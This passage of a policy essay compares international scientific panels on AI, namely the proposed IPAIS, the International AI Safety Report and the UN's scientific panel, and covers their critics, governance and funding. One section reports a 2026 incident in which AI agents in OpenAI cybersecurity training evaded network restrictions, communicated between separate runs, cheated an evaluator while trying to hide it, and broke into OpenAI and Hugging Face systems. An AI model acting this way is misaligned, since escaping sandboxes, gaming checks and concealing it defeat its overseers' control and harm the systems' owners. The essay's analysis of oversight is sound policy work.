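Others shared Lewis's complaint about the public. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and Amnesty International, sent an open letter to the British prime minister about the Bletchley summit. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they called the summit a "closed door event", too concerned with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They were more worried about people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reports similar criticism from researchers. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University warned against letting companies capture the process. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics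 scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, distrusted the focus on risk, partly because companies had accepted it so willingly, and wanted regulation to start from people's rights.

None of them was writing about the IPAIS, but much of what they wrote applies to it. Suleyman and Schmidt proposed the panel in support of that summit, and it would have had a similarly narrow focus. Suleyman and colleagues would reply that other bodies could deal with other harms, and that they had included civil society among the panel's sources of knowledge. But people affected by AI would still have no say in which questions the panel studied. Public comment on the outline and the drafts would have addressed part of this complaint, and part of Lewis's, with little extra work.

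Melugin's more basic objection would apply however open and fair the panel was. Knowledge about AI is spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and she argues that no small group can take it all in and plan around it. She thinks markets do better. This is a serious argument against an authority that decides which products people may use. It is weaker against a panel that reports what others have found, because an incomplete report can still be useful. But it does give reason to doubt that the panel could answer the op-ed's most ambitious questions, such as where models will be in three years.

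Melugin and Lewis both fail to distinguish an adviser from a regulator. Lewis wrote that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel "to regulate the technology", and Melugin, responding to Schmidt in the CEI statement, argued against "global regulation". Suleyman and Schmidt had not proposed this, and the Carnegie summary advises against it. Broughel correctly described the plan as a body that would inform policymakers. The critics could fairly reply that an official panel's advice influences lawmakers. But without a panel, lawmakers would still take advice from someone, quite possibly the companies.

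## Support for the idea and the bodies that governments set up

Five days after the op-ed appeared, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that a body like the IPCC should be the first step towards regulating AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He also wanted an international centre for AI safety research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. His plan was closer to Bremmer and Suleyman's August programme, which combined fact-finding with stronger institutions, than to the October op-ed.

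Hassabis argued that the world had responded too slowly to climate change and couldn't risk a similar delay over AI. This is a good reason to hurry but an awkward argument for copying the IPCC, because governments had been receiving its reports since soon after 1988 and still moved slowly. A panel might be necessary but achieve little alone, which is presumably why Hassabis wanted the other two bodies as well.

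On 28 November, at a conference held in Washington by the news site Axios, Schmidt again urged the creation of an international body of experts, like the IPCC, to advise world leaders (Axios, 2023). He thought the safeguards that companies add to their products "aren't enough" to control AI that could endanger humanity within five to ten years. He said it took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to agree a treaty on nuclear tests, and there was no time for that now. His tone was much more urgent than in October, when he and Suleyman had worried about over-regulation, but he proposed the same remedy. If the danger is that close, a panel with no powers looks like a small part of the answer.

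By then governments had already agreed to something quite like the panel. Schmidt may have wanted a permanent institution, which they had not created.

### The British government's version

Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reported that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, wrote on 3 October 2023 that the event was not about setting up a new institution. But on 19 October, Investing.com's *UK to launch international AI advisory group at Bletchley Park Summit* reported that Downing Street planned an advisory group modelled on the UN's climate panel.

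The op-ed came out that same morning, so it probably didn't prompt Downing Street's plan. Suleyman, Schmidt or their co-authors could have pressed the idea on British officials beforehand, and Suleyman had been making the case in print since August. But so had others, including von der Leyen, and an idea so widely shared need not have had a single origin.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set out the plan a week later. His reasoning in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) was close to the op-ed's. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He would propose a "truly global expert panel", inspired by the IPCC, to publish a report on the state of AI science. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members. He also announced a British AI Safety Institute to test new models.

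On 2 November, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced that everyone had agreed to the plan, that every country had promised to nominate experts, and that the UN Secretary-General supported it. He also said that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, would chair the first report.

Sunak had originally wanted the countries' nominees to publish the report. Under the written terms in the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain instead commissioned Bengio to write it with help from a group of academics, and the countries' representatives would sit on an advisory panel. This put researchers in charge, as Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted. But governments had agreed to a report, not an institution, so Clifford turned out to be more or less right.

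Much else in the terms resembled the Carnegie summary. The report would summarise existing research, identify gaps and make no policy recommendations. It would cover only the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union were at the summit, including the United States and China. Reviewing only existing research probably helped, because American companies wouldn't have to show their newest models to a panel with Chinese members.

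Access to the models went to governments rather than to Bengio's group. Some of the governments and companies at the summit agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release, partly through safety institutes, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Suleyman and colleagues had wanted national institutes to do the hands-on research, so this fits their design. But they had also expected companies to share detailed information with the panel, and Bengio's group got neither such an arrangement nor the job of giving early warning.

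### How the International AI Safety Report works

The project became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's group published an interim version in 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what goes in. The UK Government drew on the IPCC and similar bodies for the report's guiding principles, which include objectivity and transparency, but did not adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Advisers can record an objection, as the Irish representative did in 2024, but can't block a sentence.

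The writers rely on published sources and so face the problems of missing peer review and company-owned data that Pouget and colleagues had pointed out. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have reviewed the report, as have universities, think tanks and civil society groups. A company's reviewer can usefully correct a mistake about its own model, and can also lobby for milder wording. The writers are free to refuse, but they can't check a correction against data they haven't seen.

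The arrangement depends heavily on one government and one scientist. Britain provides the secretariat, the staff who support the writers. Kahl (2026) recounts in *One Expert, Many Seats* that in April 2025 Britain gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair. Kahl notes that Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a research funding programme and leads a project it funds. He accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks who checks how they fit together.

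This doesn't show that the International AI Safety Report is slanted, and a government that wants Bengio as chair can't easily hold a competition for the job. But a permanent institution could have rules for replacing the chair and more than one source of money. The report has survived a change of government in Britain, but it could still end if a future government stopped paying for it. Suleyman and colleagues wanted a stable funding base to prevent that.

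### The UN panel

The United Nations took longer to set up its own version. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of experts advising the Secretary-General called for an international scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Bremmer was a member of this group. Governments took up the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

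During the negotiations, governments argued over how much influence they should have on the panel, a question Suleyman and Schmidt had answered in 2023 by excluding diplomats. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on behalf of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence it. Independence from the big technology companies was much less controversial.

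The richer countries largely won. Governments have no say over the panel's findings, and the UN does not review or approve them. But the negotiators couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules of procedure. The experts therefore have to write the rules that will bind them, whereas in the IPCC governments decide the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. Suleyman and colleagues had also left governance for later discussion, and their panel might have ended up in the same position.

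Oweke adds that governments wanted to protect the panel from the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and influence over AI. Governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's technology office and preferred to draw on several agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, though the panel can ask it for "substantive support" as well as logistics.

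Choosing the members took about six months. According to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*, an open call attracted more than 2,600 applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres submitted a list of 40 names to the General Assembly. The Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026. Their three-year terms run until 11 February 2029, writes Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity, Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

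Having members serve in a personal capacity only partly protects the panel's independence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry while four of its 40 members work mainly for American technology companies. Some members also have official roles in their own countries. Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. These ties don't disqualify them, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less, but the panel needs good rules on when members should stand aside.

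The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026, with Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years. The panel had to hurry because its reports are meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments were meeting for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The forum doesn't negotiate a treaty, but it gives the panel a regular meeting at which governments are supposed to discuss its findings, which the IPAIS lacked.

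The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers a far wider range of subjects than Suleyman and Schmidt wanted. Its seven areas include health and education, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Its central warning is still that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a problem that the IPAIS would have faced, which is that policymakers need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to Business Standard (2026), the panel also found that existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

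### A first test: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The panel can publish short thematic briefs between annual reports, which get less scientific scrutiny. It released the first on 21 September 2026. From May to July that year, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They had also broken into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human had directed the individual steps.

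The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. The panel did not investigate the incident itself. METR's investigation let it check the companies' accounts, which it could not have done from their disclosures alone. For a less prominent incident there might be no outside investigation, and the panel would then have only what the company chose to publish.

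The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when one might happen. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations. This is close to Suleyman and Schmidt's idea of a body that would track solutions without proposing policy.

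The panel responded in about two months, which is impressive for a UN body. The brief came too late to warn anyone about this incident, but it used the incident to alert governments to the next one, which could also count as the early warning Suleyman and Schmidt proposed. Because it moved quickly, the panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to almost all of the panel's account of the incident. They argue that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, because the developers gave them a fixed goal and weak rules and removed the legitimate ways of reaching the goal, which led to harmful shortcuts. They think the panel should have focused on the company's conduct and legal liability instead of treating the incident mainly as a technical problem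 of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They also criticise the panel for writing as though agents had motives, for instance by saying that they "willingly" took a risk for the group.

The two explanations are compatible. A company can be careless about security while its training methods also produce agents that look for ways to cheat, and the panel made both points. When it announced the brief, it called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson and the agents' goals the more serious concern. It also discussed liability, including how hard causation is to prove and the possibility that losses would be too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case about emphasis. A panel that makes no recommendations still influences policy when it decides which cause of an incident deserves the most attention, and readers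 could reasonably ask how 40 people reached that decision.

Ahmed (2026) also criticised the panel's connections, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the panel had those ties while it was assessing OpenAI, which would be hard to defend without published rules on conflicts of interest, however sound its brief was.

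### The three designs compared

| | IPAIS (proposed 2023) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Not specified | Britain commissioned the chair; governments nominate advisers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Scope | Safety and security | Capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses |
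| Evidence | Existing research and company disclosures; perhaps help with benchmarks | Existing research | Existing research, company disclosures and outside investigations |
| Government approval | None | None; advisers comment on drafts | None |
| Company access | Voluntary and detailed | No special access; companies review drafts | Relies on disclosures; four members work for US technology companies |
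| Funding | Stable, but from no named source | Mainly the British government | Donors, with UN staff support |
| Frequency | "Regularly" | Roughly yearly, with interim updates | Yearly, with briefs in between |

Sunak and the UN's advisers both cited the IPCC as their model, as Suleyman and Schmidt had. Yet neither resulting body gives governments the line-by-line approval that distinguishes the IPCC. Suleyman and Schmidt, among others, had preferred to leave this out. Without it, both bodies face the risk that Pouget and colleagues identified, that governments will ignore findings they did not help shape.

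Governments now have roughly the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues recommended, except that the UN's report is also quick and independent of governments. The two bodies' work overlaps more than intended, particularly on the risks of advanced AI, and Bengio has led both. If the bodies agree about those risks, governments should give that agreement less weight than they would give two independent opinions.

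The largest gap is in access to companies' information. Companies share some of it voluntarily, as Suleyman and Schmidt had hoped, but mostly with safety institutes and private evaluators such as METR. The two scientific bodies mainly see what becomes public. Perhaps a body dedicated to safety, with firm promises of confidentiality, would have learned more. But it would have needed to offer companies something in return, and an advisory panel has little to offer beyond its reputation.

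### The seven authors since 2023

None of the seven is a member of the UN panel. Bremmer came closest to helping create one of the new bodies, through his work with the UN's advisers. The advisers' recommendation is closer to what his firm suggested in August 2023, with the United Nations as convener, than to the Carnegie summary, which he also signed and which named no convener.

The others have mostly been involved through their organisations. In 2024 Suleyman moved to run consumer AI at Microsoft, which reviews the International AI Safety Report and now has an employee on the UN panel. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also reviews the report, as does RAND, which Matheny led when he signed the summary. The Carnegie Endowment, under Cuéllar, published Pouget and colleagues' study of how to organise such assessments.
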